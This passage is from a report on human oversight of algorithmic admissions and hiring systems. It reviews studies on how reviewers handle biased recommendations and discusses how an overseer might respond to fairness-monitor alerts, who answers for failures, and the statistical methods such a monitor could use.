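The advice was easy to follow because the four qualified candidates were about equally good. Their files offered little reason to reject a recommendation, and participants could use it to break the tie. No single choice was clearly unfair, and the bias appeared only across many choices. The experiment is strong evidence that bias can pass through a human reviewer when nothing in the files contradicts the system's advice. It does not show that people would reject a clearly better candidate because a system told them to.

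This also helps explain why the Joint Research Centre's professionals followed advice so much less. They chose between people who could differ in age, education, income and interview score, and they had just stated their preferences about those characteristics. The studies also measured advice-following differently, so neither 55% nor 90% is a general rate at which people follow software's advice.

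Participants' opinions of the recommendations were a poor guide to how much the recommendations affected them. When severely biased advice favoured non-white candidates for high-status jobs, even participants who said the recommendations were of poor quality were about 45% less likely to choose mostly white candidates than they were without advice.

Other participants said that the recommendations had not been important to their decisions. Their choices changed by only about 4% on average when severely biased advice matched common stereotypes about race and status, but by about 49% when it contradicted those stereotypes. Wilson and colleagues think this may be because stereotypical bias is easier to notice. This part of the analysis was exploratory, but it suggests that a monitor could be good at catching bias that overseers do not expect. Most overseers know to look for familiar prejudices,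 but a decision system can learn to favour or penalise groups that nobody thought to watch.

The researchers also tested a possible remedy, the implicit association test. It measures how quickly people connect groups with ideas, in this case races with high or low status, and some employers use such tests in bias training. In half of the experimental conditions, participants took the test before the screening task, and in the other half they took it afterwards. Participants who took the test first were up to 13% more likely to choose candidates who did not fit the stereotype.

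This result is weaker than it sounds. Task order had a statistically significant effect that depended on the job's status, but no direct comparison between particular conditions was significant. The 13% figure also combines rounds with and without biased advice, so it does not measure how much the test reduced the influence of biased software. People's test scores did not help predict their choices. If the effect is real, it may come from reminding people of stereotypes, which a university could do in other ways.

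### Recruiters at a Danish job portal

Evidence from real recruiting is more encouraging. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) analysed 27 months of work at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal and Kaya's employer. When a company has a vacancy, a Jobindex recruiter searches a database of more than 180,000 CVs and contacts suitable people. Since 2023, software has first offered the recruiter a list of 100 recommended candidates, which the recruiter can check or skip before searching the database by hand.

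The study covers 58,765 vacancies and about 1.35 million contacts with candidates. Its measure of fairness is the rate at which women with a CV in the database were chosen, divided by the rate for men. A ratio of 1 means equal rates, and a ratio below 1 means that women were less likely to be chosen. The average ratios were:

| Candidates | Women's rate divided by men's rate |
|---|---|
| The software's top recommendations, if recruiters had contacted them all automatically | 0.699 |
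| People contacted when recruiters skipped the list | 0.813 |
| People contacted when recruiters checked the list | 0.854 |
| Of these, people from the list | 0.791 |
| Of these, people the recruiters found in later searches | 0.876 |

Recruiters who checked the list therefore contacted a more balanced set of people than the software would have, or than recruiters who skipped it did. Kaya and Bogers conclude that recruiters and software together select more fairly than either does alone. When recruiters checked the list, the ratio also rose as they looked more closely, from 0.734 for people whose summary they saw to 0.783 for people whose CV they opened and 0.854 for people they contacted. This fits the idea that careful attention makes selection fairer, though the study did not vary how closely recruiters looked.

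The advantage of the combination is less certain than the advantage over the software alone. Recruiters chose when to check the list, often based on how difficult a vacancy seemed and its industry, so the two sets of vacancies may have differed from the start. The software's recommendations suggest that they did. Its top recommendations had a ratio of 0.710 for vacancies where recruiters checked the list and 0.699 for all vacancies, which implies roughly 0.68 where they skipped it. A gap of about 0.03 therefore probably existed before any recruiter acted, and the final gap between the two ways of working was only 0.04.

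The measure has limits too. Kaya and Bogers call it conditional demographic parity, a relative of the measure that Wachter and colleagues proposed for courts, but their main results compare all women and men with an available CV, whether or not they were qualified for the job. An average can also hide large differences between jobs. Recruiters contacted men at a higher rate in about 85% of the 87 job categories, but the ratio was 0.64 among carpenters and joiners and 1.39 among executives and board members. Jobindex also does not know who was hired.

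### Why the field study points the other way

The recruiters at Jobindex made a biased system's results fairer, whereas participants in the two experiments left much of the bias uncorrected. Several differences between the studies could explain the different results.

The most obvious difference is that Jobindex hides candidates' names, photos, dates of birth and gender from its recruiters. They could still guess a candidate's gender from other details, but they could not easily favour men on purpose or notice that the software did. In the experiments, participants could see gender, nationality or race, so they could act on their own preferences or adopt the system's bias. Hiding these details may therefore have helped, but the study cannot establish that, because Jobindex hid them throughout the period.

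The recruiters at Jobindex could also ignore a poor list and search the whole database. This later search was the fairest part of the combined process, fairer than the review of the recommendations. Participants in the experiments, who had to choose between two applicants or pick three out of five, could correct a biased recommendation only by choosing against it. Unica's position is closer to theirs, because she judges one score at a time and cannot look for other applicants.

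The studies differed in the bias they examined and in their design. Wilson and colleagues gave some participants recommendations for one race only, while the software at Jobindex had a milder bias and recommended both women and men. The experiments isolated the effect of advice by assigning it to people or varying it between rounds. The field study observed what experienced staff did with real vacancies, so it is more realistic but provides weaker evidence about causes.

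The results are therefore compatible. Human review reduced the bias at Jobindex but did not remove it, since women were still less likely than men to be contacted. An organisation that wants the same benefit should consider whether a human is involved, what its reviewers can see and what alternatives they have.

### A fairness dashboard for people without technical training

*Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias* (2026) comes closest of the four studies to testing a fairness monitor, and is the only one that gave people a tool for finding unfairness. Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues built FairAware, a dashboard that shows how a job recommendation system treats different groups of job seekers.

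FairAware displays two measures of group fairness and two of individual fairness. It combines all four into an overall score, and users can decide how much each measure counts.

The researchers recruited 35 HR employees and 35 job seekers online. After a short tutorial, participants took a test on how the dashboard worked. They then used it for about 17 minutes on average to find the most disadvantaged group for a characteristic of their choice, set their own priorities among the measures, and look for the cause of a bias. Afterwards they retook the test. The researchers had invented the data and deliberately included biases in it.

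Of the 70 participants, 42 correctly named the most disadvantaged group. Another 14 gave unclear answers, such as "gender" instead of "female", and 14 were wrong. On average, successful participants spent longer on the task and were younger. Neither understanding of the measures nor confidence predicted success, and HR employees did no better than job seekers.

The median score on the test was only 39.6% before people used the dashboard and 43.2% afterwards. The questions were deliberately difficult, and 72% of the marks depended on understanding FairAware's overall score, so the results don't show how much people understood about fairness in general. The test was also new, so nobody can say what score would be good enough for the job. But the results show that people could find the right group without understanding much of the dashboard's information about it. Verheyden and colleagues explain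 that the dashboard makes the worst-scoring groups visible at a glance.

Participants were also poor judges of their own understanding. How well they felt they understood the tool correlated only weakly with how well they did on the test (0.26, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one). Felt understanding correlated more strongly with previous familiarity with fairness measures (0.51), but people who had met such measures before were hardly more likely to be right. Similarly, seven people named a diagram of possible causes of bias as the most helpful part of the dashboard, but only two of them had used it for the task it was designed for.

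Unica could likewise see that Alexa and her counterpart have very different scores without understanding that the contract determines how different the scores may be, or that the counterpart is invented. She might then uphold a false alarm or be unable to explain her decision. Verheyden and colleagues recommend building short questions into such tools, for example whether a score would go up or down if a group's treatment got worse. A monitor could ask Unica similar questions during her training and explain any she got wrong.

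FairAware differs greatly from a monitor like Unica's because its users explore results for whole groups at their own pace instead of receiving an alert about one person. The dashboard would therefore suit a compliance officer better. The study had no comparison group without the dashboard, so it cannot show how much the tool helped. Every participant was looking for a bias that existed, so the study also cannot show how often the dashboard would lead people to see unfairness in a fair system.

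### What an evaluator can infer about a new monitor

None of the four studies compares overseers with and without a fairness monitor that raises alerts during use. Biewer and colleagues planned such a comparison for hiring decisions. Anyone considering a monitor should ask its developer whether that trial, or one like it, has produced results for the product. If not, the claim that the monitor improves oversight is a hypothesis, even if the software reliably detects breaches of its contract.

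The existing studies show that an organisation cannot assume its staff will filter out a system's bias without help. Some of the bias got through in both experiments, and a gap remained even at Jobindex, where the results were best. There is therefore a problem for a monitor to solve, although its size will depend on the organisation.

The most consistent finding is that people's opinions are poor evidence of how well they oversee a system. Professionals rated an openly discriminatory system as no less fair than one that ignored gender and nationality. People who dismissed recommendations as poor still followed them. Users of FairAware felt they understood it for reasons that had little to do with whether they did. These studies used different tasks and participants, which makes the shared pattern more convincing. An evaluator should therefore give very little weight to a supplier's survey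 in which overseers say a monitor makes them more confident.

These percentages can't be used to predict how people will respond to a monitor's alerts, because the studies tested recommendations about whom to choose, while an alert gives people reason to doubt a score they already have. If Unica treats alerts as Wilson's participants treated recommendations, she will uphold most of them, including the false alarms. If she treats them as the Joint Research Centre's professionals treated their advice, she will ignore many that are correct. Either response would undermine a monitor that performs well in technical tests.

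Testing general warnings about bias is also a poor substitute for testing alerts. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study got one warning, before they started, that their system might lead them to discriminate. An alert concerns a particular applicant and arrives when the overseer can still act, so it might work where the general warning failed. It might also fail for the same reason the warning did, if people see the unfairness but don't think it is their place to object.

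A trial of a new monitor should therefore include a bias that staff would expect and one they wouldn't. The files should look as they do in practice, because it may matter whether staff can see names and photos. The evaluator should compare both the scores and the final decisions across groups. Otherwise the trial could show that Unica corrects more unfair scores but miss any new unfairness she introduces by overriding scores.

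## Acting on an alert and answering for the decision

An alert gives Unica a reason to look again at one score. She then has to decide what to do about the applicant, whether to tell anyone else, and whether she can defend the result. The admissions case has three alerts among 4,096 applicants, and each needs a different response.

### Alexa's low score

Alexa faces rejection, while her synthetic counterpart, Syntbad, would remain under consideration even though his degree is from the university ranked one place below hers. Most students at her university, but not at his, are people of colour.

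Unica should first confirm that the system received the right facts about Alexa, because a typing error needs a different remedy from a fault in the scoring. She should also ask whether any difference between the two universities could justify the gap. If nothing does, she may set the score aside and judge the file herself. This keeps Alexa under consideration but doesn't guarantee her a place. Unica shouldn't simply give her Syntbad's score, since his score might be the wrong one.

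The alert gives Unica enough moral reason to stop the automatic rejection, because attending a slightly higher-ranked university is no reason to turn someone away. That is true whatever Alexa's ethnic origin. A lawyer would also need to know whether the scoring puts an ethnic group at a disadvantage, which Unica can't establish from one file. She should pass her findings to a compliance officer and leave the legal question open.

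Unica has already seen the low score, and Sterz and colleagues warn that such a number can act as an anchor, making people notice mainly the facts that fit it. A colleague who read Alexa's file without seeing either score could judge it more independently. Sterz and colleagues also suggest that overseers may leave bad outputs alone if they have to file a report after every override. The university could avoid this by asking for a short reason every time Unica upholds or dismisses an alert.

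### John's average score

John's average score would normally take him to the next stage, but Unica rejects him after checking his weak record, which includes a grade average of 1.8 and a test result of 13%. Biewer and colleagues present this as a case where she successfully catches unfairness in his favour.

What Unica has found is that John's score was probably inaccurate. Her reasons for rejecting him come from his own file, so they don't show that the score was unfair. Rejecting him might even create an unfairness. Suppose the system wrongly adds 30 points for any test result of 13% or more, and the fairness contract permits a difference of 8 points for each percentage point in the test:

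| Applicant | Test result | Nearest counterpart without the bonus | Permitted difference | Actual difference | Alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| John | 13% | 12% | 8 | 30 | Yes |
| Mara | 16% | 12% | 32 | 30 | No |

Mara and John have the same grades and went to the same university. Both owe their place in the next stage to the faulty bonus, but only John loses his place, because his result happens to be close to the point where the bonus begins.

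Before acting on the alert, Unica should look for unflagged applicants like Mara. She should also check how the system read John's grades. An average of 1.8 is poor on the American scale, where the top grade is usually 4.0, but good on the German scale, where the top grade is 1.0. A system that confused the two would overrate weak applicants with American grades and underrate strong ones, which would be a much bigger problem than John's score.

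It is unclear whether Unica may reject John. Her original instructions let her spare someone below the threshold from rejection, but they don't clearly let her reject someone above it. In the retelling by Baum and colleagues, she must decide the case herself whenever she suspects unfair scoring, which would cover John. The university should settle this before the first alert.

The safer rule is to let people like John through. If Unica wrongly lets him through, someone will look at his application again at the next stage, but if she wrongly rejects him, his application is over.

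Discrimination law probably allows Unica to look more closely at John merely because the monitor flagged him. But if her rejections of flagged applicants fell mainly on one ethnic group, her own practice could be discriminatory. The flag could also bias her review, because a person who opens a file expecting an undeserved score will probably pay most attention to its weaknesses. Sterz and colleagues describe a related conflict in people who both oversee a system and use it to choose the best candidates. Unica has both roles, and she is acting as a selector when she predicts that John will fail as a student.

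### Eugene's top score

Eugene's top score seems too high for his record, but Biewer and colleagues say this does not affect him, because a lower score would also have taken him to the next stage.

That is true only if nobody uses the score again. If the admissions committee sees it, or the university uses it to award scholarships, Eugene could gain an advantage over a better applicant. Unica has no reason to reject Eugene, but she should find out who else will use the score and, if necessary, attach a warning or ask for it to be removed.

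Any moral complaint would come from the people who compete with him. His alert matters legally mostly as part of a record that might reveal a pattern. It is also psychologically the easiest of the three to ignore, because the immediate decision doesn't depend on it. Unica should still report it, since the same fault could push another applicant over or under the threshold.

### Is it fair to re-examine only flagged applicants?

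The alert gives Alexa a second chance that thousands of other applicants don't get. A rejected applicant without an alert might object that having a person read their application would have helped them too.

The objection is a weak reason not to help Alexa, because Unica has evidence that something went wrong with her score, and ignoring that evidence would help nobody else. But the objection does show that correcting only her score is not enough. Other people from her university may have lost points for the same reason without triggering an alert, perhaps because the search ran out of time. Once Unica upholds an alert, it should look for the fault and rescore everyone the fault may have affected.

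Selective checking is harder to defend when it can remove an applicant from the list. John faces a full review of his record, while other applicants with the same score pass on that score alone. If the university wants to remove weak applicants from the middle of the list, it should apply the same test to everyone there.

### From one override to suspending the system

If the monitor finds many problems, or especially worrying ones, Biewer and colleagues expect Unica to make sure nobody uses the system until the cause is clear. They add that the university should arguably stop using a systematically unfair system, unless it can avoid the problem by restricting the system's use, for example by not using it for a particular group.

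Unica may not have the power to do this. Gaube and colleagues set out who may do what in a hiring example, where software transcribes recorded interviews and scores each applicant's fit for the job from 0 to 100%. Poor audio causes transcription errors, especially for people whose first language isn't English, and these errors can lower their scores. A hiring manager gets warnings about audio quality and transcription errors, and can ignore a score and assess the applicant independently. A technician watches for shifts in the scores of different groups, and a compliance officer judges whether reported problems are fairness issues. The technician and the compliance officer can stop the scoring, but the hiring manager can only report problems to them.

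Neither paper gives a number of alerts that should trigger each step. In the hiring example, all three people rely on their training, their duties and their own discretion. Discretion makes sense for a single score, but it is risky for a suspension, because the people who would have to stop the system may also have a deadline to meet. A university could start with rules like these and adjust them with experience:

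| Step | Trigger | Who acts | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review one score | Any alert | Unica | Check the file, uphold or dismiss the alert, and record why |
| Test for a wider fault | One upheld alert in which a better record led to a lower score or a protected group may be affected; otherwise, two upheld alerts with a feature in common | A technician, after Unica's report | Change only the suspect feature in every file and compare the scores |
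| Pause rejections | The test finds the same fault in other scores, or there are far more upheld alerts than usual | One named manager | Hold all rejections that the fault could affect |
| Restrict or withdraw the system | Nobody can find and repair the fault, or it returns | The compliance officer | Have staff decide the affected cases, or all cases, by hand |

Alexa's alert alone would justify the second step. The technician could replace the university in each of the 4,096 files with the one ranked just below it and count how many scores rise. The university would then have evidence about the whole system without waiting for more alerts.

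Two alerts that share a feature are a reason to test the system but not to suspend it. If a fifth of all applicants attended universities like Alexa's, two unrelated alerts would both concern such applicants 4% of the time. A match that rare seems unlikely to be a coincidence, but people can find something in common between almost any two files.

For the third step, the university needs to know how many upheld alerts are usual. Suppose the average over many years is three per admissions round. If upheld alerts occur independently, eight or more will appear by chance in only about 1.2% of rounds, so eight would be a reasonable trigger. A single earlier round with three upheld alerts would not be enough to estimate the average, because it is compatible with a long-run average of anything from about 0.6 to 8.8. A steady number would not show that the system is fair, since it could be equally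 unfair every year.

Pausing rejections is less disruptive than stopping all admissions, because most rejection letters can wait a few days. The legal duty to suspend the system may still apply before the university reaches its own trigger.

Each step also needs one person who must respond by a set date. When Gaube and colleagues worked through the hiring example, they noticed that two designated overseers might each leave the responsibility to the other. AlgoSoc's *Interactive workshop* (2025) describes a similar problem among participants playing developers, users and people affected by a system. Each group thought it had little control and assumed the others had more, although all had the same information. These are impressions from one workshop, but they suggest that a report sent to everyone may go unanswered.

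### What Unica must know to be responsible

Biewer and colleagues argue that the monitor also makes it possible to hold Unica morally responsible. People are responsible for a decision only if they know enough about its effects, and this knowledge is also one of the four conditions of effective oversight. At a minimum, Unica should have good grounds to believe that her decisions don't add to the unfairness in the world. She can't have those grounds if all she sees is an unexplained score. The monitor gives her some, so in the team's view she is no longer a mere "button-pusher".

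They want to solve a problem known as the responsibility gap. In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that the makers and operators of a machine that learns can't always predict or control what it will do, so it seems unjust to hold them responsible for the results. In Alexa's case, the supplier may never have intended to penalise her university, and without an alert Unica would not know that the system was penalising it.

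The gap is smaller than this suggests. When the university bought the system, it knew or should have known that nobody could fully explain the scores. It can therefore answer for choosing to reject people based on those scores, even if nobody foresaw the particular fault. Ignorance is a better excuse for Unica, who didn't choose the system.

### Whether an alert gives her a reason

In *From responsibility to reason-giving explainable artificial intelligence* (2022), Schmidt, Baum and colleagues argue that closing a responsibility gap often requires a human who is directly responsible for each decision. They say this responsibility requires an explanation of the system's recommendation, ideally one that gives reasons. The paper focuses on a case where the human and the system disagree.

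If Unica thinks an applicant is promising and the system gives a low score, she needs the reasons for the score to tell whether the system picked up something she missed or made a mistake. Schmidt argues in *That wasn't me!* that recruiters who understand a recommendation to turn an applicant away and still follow it also understand the moral significance of doing so, and that others can hold them accountable.

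A synthetic counterpart gives Unica only part of such an explanation, because it shows one change that would have altered the score but not why the system gave the original score. That is nearly enough in Alexa's case, since it is hard to imagine a good reason for penalising a higher-ranked university. But Unica still doesn't know why John's weak record earned an average score, so although she can give her own reasons for rejecting him, she can't say whether there was a good reason for the system to let him through.

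Unica has no alert and no explanation of the scores for the other 4,093 applicants. So the monitor makes her much better able to answer for three decisions, but only slightly better for the rest.

### Tracking and tracing

In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for meaningful human control over an autonomous system, which concern its designers and users as well as its overseer. The first, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts. The second, tracing, requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and recognise their own moral responsibility for its effects.

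The scoring software alone fails the tracking condition in Alexa's case because it responds to a difference that nobody at the university would accept as a reason. The software, the monitor and Unica together can meet the condition if Unica corrects the score. They still fail it for anyone affected by the same fault whose case doesn't trigger an alert.

Tracing often leads to someone other than Unica. The person who should answer first depends on what went wrong:

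| What went wrong | Who should answer first |
|---|---|
| Unica had the time and authority to check an alert, but dismissed it unread | Unica |
| Unica had thirty seconds for an alert that needed an hour | Whoever arranged her work |
| The contract permitted an indefensible difference, so no alert appeared | Whoever approved the contract |
| The search was too short to find a breach | Whoever set the time limit, if they knew or should have known the risk |
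| Unica reported a pattern and nothing happened | Whoever received the report |

More than one person can be responsible for the same failure. Sterz and colleagues allow for this because an overseer and her employer may both have had the knowledge, power and self-control to prevent it.

### When the overseer takes the blame

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) uses several high-profile accidents with automated systems, and the media coverage of them, to describe how people can blame a human who had little control over what happened. EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers, explains that a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash, whereas a moral crumple zone protects the technological system at the expense of the nearest human operator.

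A monitor could put Unica in that position. Without one, she can say she had no way of knowing a score was unfair, but once she has one, the university can point to an alert on her screen, even if she had hundreds to check that day. It could also blame her for an unfair score that had no alert, arguing that it had given her a tool for finding such scores.

The monitor gives Unica more information but no more time or authority, and people may overestimate how much she knew. This is a serious problem for the claim that the monitor restores responsibility. Biewer and colleagues are right that she can answer for a case like Alexa's, but only if she could investigate it and change the result. If she couldn't, the alert makes her easier to blame but no more responsible.

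The university can reduce this risk by recording how long Unica had for each alert, what she was allowed to do and what happened to her reports. If it logged only the alerts and her decisions, every failure would look like her fault.

### When oversight makes a flawed system look acceptable

Ben Green raised a broader objection in 2022. Sterz and colleagues report that he analysed 41 policy documents on human oversight and found too little evidence that people can do what the policies expect. Green argues that requiring oversight can therefore legitimise flawed systems, because governments can point to the human reviewer while the faults remain.

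AlgoSoc gives a version of this worry based on real systems in health care and welfare. Participants in its workshop concluded that people were supposed to catch unfairness in systems built on their own biased intuitions, which made the unfairness hard for them to see. A monitor might help because it compares scores without relying on Unica's intuitions, but it won't help if whoever wrote the fairness contract shared the bias.

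A monitor could also make Green's problem worse. After correcting Alexa's score, the university could advertise that its overseer catches unfair decisions, and keep a system that should never have scored anyone. But the monitor also creates evidence against the system that nobody would otherwise have. Which effect is stronger depends on what the university does with that evidence. An evaluator should ask which findings would make the university stop using the system, and whether the university wrote them down beforehand. If no finding would make it stop, Green's objection applies in full.

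### What Unica may conclude when no alert appears

If the monitor raises no alert about an applicant, Unica may conclude only that the monitor found no breach of the contract in the time it had.

A whole admissions round without alerts is stronger evidence, but how strong depends on what share of breaches the monitor detects. If it detects 75% of them and there are three breaches, it would miss all three only about 1.6% of the time. If it detects 20% and there are ten, it would still miss all ten about 11% of the time. Both figures assume that the misses are independent. If the monitor can't detect one kind of unfairness, they aren't, and it could miss hundreds of cases of that kind.

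Unica can learn more by reading a random sample of the unflagged files herself. Suppose 1,000 applicants fall below the threshold without an alert, and she reads 50 of their files and finds nothing unfair. The share of unfair scores could still be as high as about 6%, or 60 people. Her check gives limited reassurance, but it provides evidence that doesn't depend on the monitor or its contract, and it might reveal a problem the monitor can't detect.

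If a rejected applicant asks whether the score was fair, Unica can say that the monitor looked for similar applicants with very different scores and found none. She can vouch for the score herself only if she has read the file and has her own reasons for thinking it was right.

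## What the three assessments ask of engineers

Engineers would have to provide much of what philosophers, lawyers and psychologists want from a fairness monitor. They can do some of this with existing methods. The rest needs new research, or a decision that engineers have no authority to make.

| Discipline | Open question | Methods available | What remains unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy | How can a university obtain and defend a distance between people? | Calculating it from people's answers about who is similar | Whose answers should count |
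| Philosophy | How can the search avoid applicants who could not exist? | Rules for valid files; comparison with past applicants | Unusual real people look implausible too |
| Law | Do unfair scores fall mainly on one group? | Statistical tests on logged alerts | Too few alerts; harm that never triggers one |
| Law | Will the records convince a court? | Logs that let others repeat each comparison | Access to old versions of the system |
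| Psychology | Which alerts should reach the overseer? | Ranking and merging alerts | How much a miss matters |
| Psychology | How should the monitor report that it found nothing? | Plain wording, tested on users | Whether the wording works after thousands of cases |
| Psychology | How should it present a counterpart? | Graphs and side-by-side files | Which display helps people decide well |

### Learning a distance from people's answers

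Computer scientists use the term metric learning for calculating a distance from people's comparisons. Many of its methods look for a Mahalanobis distance:

d(x, y) = √[(x − y)ᵀ K (x − y)]

Here x − y lists the differences between two people's facts, and K is a table of weights. For Unica's three facts, K contains six separate weights, one for each fact and one for each pair of facts. The weights for pairs can let a strong test result partly make up for weak grades. But the formula uses only differences, so a one-place difference in the university ranking counts the same at the top as at the bottom, unless engineers rescale the ranking first.

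The methods require different judgements from people. Ilvento (2019), in *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness*, assumes an arbiter who knows the field and has no explicit biases, and uses a limited number of questions to approximate how far apart the arbiter considers two people to be. Some of these questions require a numerical answer. *Operationalizing Individual Fairness with Pairwise Fair Representations* (2019) doubts that experts can say how similar two people are, so it asks them only which people are equally deserving. *An Empirical Study on Learning Fairness Metrics for COMPAS Data* (2019) suggests that reusing people's past judgements of individuals may be easier than collecting new comparisons. A university would then be reusing old admissions decisions, along with any prejudice in them.

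*Two Simple Ways to Learn Individual Fairness Metrics from Data* (2020), by Mukherjee and colleagues, presents two methods, FACE and EXPLORE, as a first stage in training fair systems. A monitor could also use the distance metrics these methods produce.

Olson, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models*, ask whether person i is more like person j or person k. Ilvento's method requires perfect answers to such questions. Theirs allows for mistakes, and assumes that people make more of them when the two distances are nearly equal:

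P(the expert chooses k) = e^(d(i,j)²) ÷ [e^(d(i,j)²) + e^(d(i,k)²)]

If the squared distance is 2 to j and 1 to k, the expert correctly chooses k about 73% of the time. The algorithm makes a rough first estimate of the weights, then adjusts them step by step to maximize the probability of the answers it received. On five datasets, systems trained with the learned distance scored within 1% of the same fairness result when the team measured them with the true distance.

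But a computer generated all the answers from a distance the team had chosen, so the tests involved no prejudice or disagreement. For 120 invented people, the team also sampled half of all possible questions, about 840,000, which would take one person more than 2,300 hours to answer at ten seconds each. Unica's university has only six weights to find, so it should need far fewer answers.

### What happens when real people answer

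Shah (2026), in *Elicited Adaptation*, asked people such questions using COMPAS data. For each of two populations, African-American and white defendants, ten annotators read files that did not mention race and judged whether the two defendants in each of 500 pairs were similar. Agreement was moderate, at 0.55 and 0.51, where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

A separate study measured how far apart people think the scores of two similar defendants may be. This limit corresponds to the permitted difference in a fairness contract, which can't be set from questions about similarity alone. Thirty Black and thirty white respondents each judged 200 pairs. On a scale from 0 to 1, the median cut-off was 0.035 for Black respondents and 0.060 for white respondents, a gap that could be due to chance. Cut-offs varied more between individuals, with the middle half running from 0.020 to 0.100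 among Black respondents and from 0.035 to 0.178 among white respondents. A university that adopted its panel's median would therefore enforce a limit that many panel members thought too strict or too lax.

Satisfying everyone can require larger changes to scores than satisfying any one group. In an example adapted from Shah, four applicants score 0, 30, 60 and 90. One panel says that the two lowest should be within 15 points of each other, and so should the two highest. Another panel says that the middle two should be within 15 points of each other. The university can satisfy either panel by moving scores by 7.5 points. To satisfy both, it has to shrink the gap between the lowest and highest applicants from 90 points to 45, which means moving each of those two by 22.5 points.

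In the same paper, Shah warns anyone who buys a monitor that a system can stop breaking the fairness rule even as its scores become worse estimates of risk. Shah took a system that predicts reoffending and pulled every score towards the midpoint, shrinking all gaps to a tenth of their size. The share of comparisons that broke the rule fell from 22% to zero. Accuracy stayed at 68% because every score remained on the same side of the midpoint.

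A supplier could also shrink the gaps between the outputs of Unica's system, move the rejection threshold to match, and reject exactly the same people without triggering alerts. The university could prevent this by measuring the gaps in percentiles instead of points, since shrinking the point gaps doesn't change anyone's rank.

### Counterparts who could be real people

Engineers can exclude impossible counterparts with simple rules, for example that nobody aged 30 has 25 years of work experience. Such rules matter little for Unica's three facts, because almost any combination could occur. They matter more for a system with fifty facts, where changing one may contradict several others.

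Rules don't catch files that are possible but very odd. To catch these, the monitor could measure how far a counterpart is from the nearest real applicant in the university's archive. Gupta and colleagues ran this kind of search on a sequence of 10.5 million records, so the archive should not be too large to search.

A filter could wrongly treat rare people as implausible. If only five earlier applicants had come to university through vocational training, most counterparts for a sixth would be very different from anyone in the archive. Deleting those counterparts would remove the comparisons most likely to expose unfairness to that applicant. The monitor should label odd counterparts, show the nearest real case, and let Unica decide whether to dismiss them.

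### Finding group patterns in the alert log

Biewer and colleagues propose analysing logged alerts for group patterns but do not specify a test. A suitable one comes from Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, who designed it for complaints from individuals. It checks whether a group's share of the complaints is more than β times its share of the population, and keeps a running total of evidence for each group. Applied to alerts, the total changes as follows:

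- If the flagged applicant belongs to the group, add ln[1 + λ(1 − βs)].
- If not, add ln(1 − λβs), which is negative.
- Report the group when its total reaches ln(number of groups ÷ α).

Here, s is the group's share of all applicants, and λ is a weight between 0 and 1 that adapts to earlier alerts. The chance of ever wrongly reporting any group is at most α, even if someone looks at the totals after every alert.

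Suppose a group makes up 10% of applicants, the university tests 20 groups, β is 1.2 and α is 0.1. The total then has to reach 5.3, and each alert about the group adds at most 0.63. Even if every alert concerned this group, the test would need at least nine alerts. If 30% of alerts concerned it, the test would need about 53 alerts on average, or about 18 admissions rounds at three alerts per round.

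One university's log is therefore too small unless its monitor raises many more alerts. Universities that use the same system could pool their logs through the supplier. In simulations with US mortgage data, where every rejected applicant complained, the test by Dai and colleagues needed an average of about 500 reports to identify a group at β = 1.2 and almost 10,000 at β = 1.8.

A group can also appear often in the log because the monitor finds breaches more easily for its members. Dai and colleagues handle the same problem in complaints by assuming a limit, b, on how much more readily a group reports harm than people do on average. If the group is over-represented by a factor of β, its true rate of harm is at least β ÷ b times the average. For example, if β is 1.75 and b is at most 1.25, its members suffer harm at least 1.4 times as often as average. For alerts, engineers could estimate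 b by planting the same faults in files from every group and counting how many the monitor finds. They should also run the test separately for applicants who scored below their counterparts, since alerts like John's and Eugene's may point to a group the system favours.

The log can identify applicants by code, while an outside body holds their answers about ethnic origin, so that Unica doesn't see protected grounds. The joint calculation that He and colleagues tested with InfoJobs could combine the log with those answers. The test requires the group of each flagged applicant, but only overall shares for everyone else. The outside body should still ask all applicants, because asking only flagged ones would reveal who had been flagged. It should also give its results to a compliance officer instead of Unica, because Unica could work out Alexa's ethnic origin if she saw the totals after each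 alert.

This analysis can't replace a group monitor, because the log doesn't record harm that never breaks the fairness contract, such as a gradual penalty for part-time work.

### Records that others can check

An alert is useful as evidence only if someone who distrusts the university can repeat the comparison. For that, the record needs:

- the applicant's facts exactly as the system received them, the counterpart's facts, and both scores
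- the versions of the decision system and the fairness contract
- the search's time limit and random starting value
- what Unica decided, when, and why

The university should also log searches that found nothing. Otherwise nobody could calculate how often alerts occur, or tell a period without problems from one when the monitor was switched off. The university could give an outside body a digital fingerprint of each day's log, which would expose later changes without disclosing the contents.

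The decision system is the weak point, because nobody can rerun Alexa's case if the supplier replaces the system and deletes the old version. A university that buys its scoring software should require the supplier to keep old versions for as long as applicants can sue. The law sets that period, and data protection law limits how long the university may keep the applicants' files.

### Separating the fairness standard from the workload

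If Unica loosens the contract because it gets too many alerts, it will be changing its definition of fair treatment because it is short of staff.

It would be better to log every breach and decide separately which ones should interrupt her. Engineers can rank breaches by their normalised score, by the plausibility of the counterpart, and by whether the applicant faces rejection. They can also merge alerts with the same apparent cause. The threshold for interrupting her depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, which the university has to decide. The university also has to assign someone to review the breaches that Unica doesn't see, because the log will show that the university knew about them.

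### What the overseer should see

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* used workshops to find out what overseers want from an interface. Four groups of people with backgrounds in computer science or psychology oversaw an AI system that graded student tests. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. Participants often tried to check everything, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to use what they knew of the system's weaknesses to look for undeserved points, or to focus on borderline cases.

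The groups then designed interfaces on paper. Their discussions revealed four needs, which could translate to Unica's job like this:

| What participants needed | What Unica's screen could offer |
|---|---|
| A clear understanding of their role and tasks | The actions she may take on each kind of alert, including for applicants above the threshold |
| Insight into what the AI can do and how it decides | A list of faults that staff have already confirmed |
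| A meaningful contribution to the work | A chance to judge the file before seeing the score, and news of what happened to her reports |
| Exchange with other overseers and with the AI | A way to get a second opinion from a colleague who hasn't seen the score |

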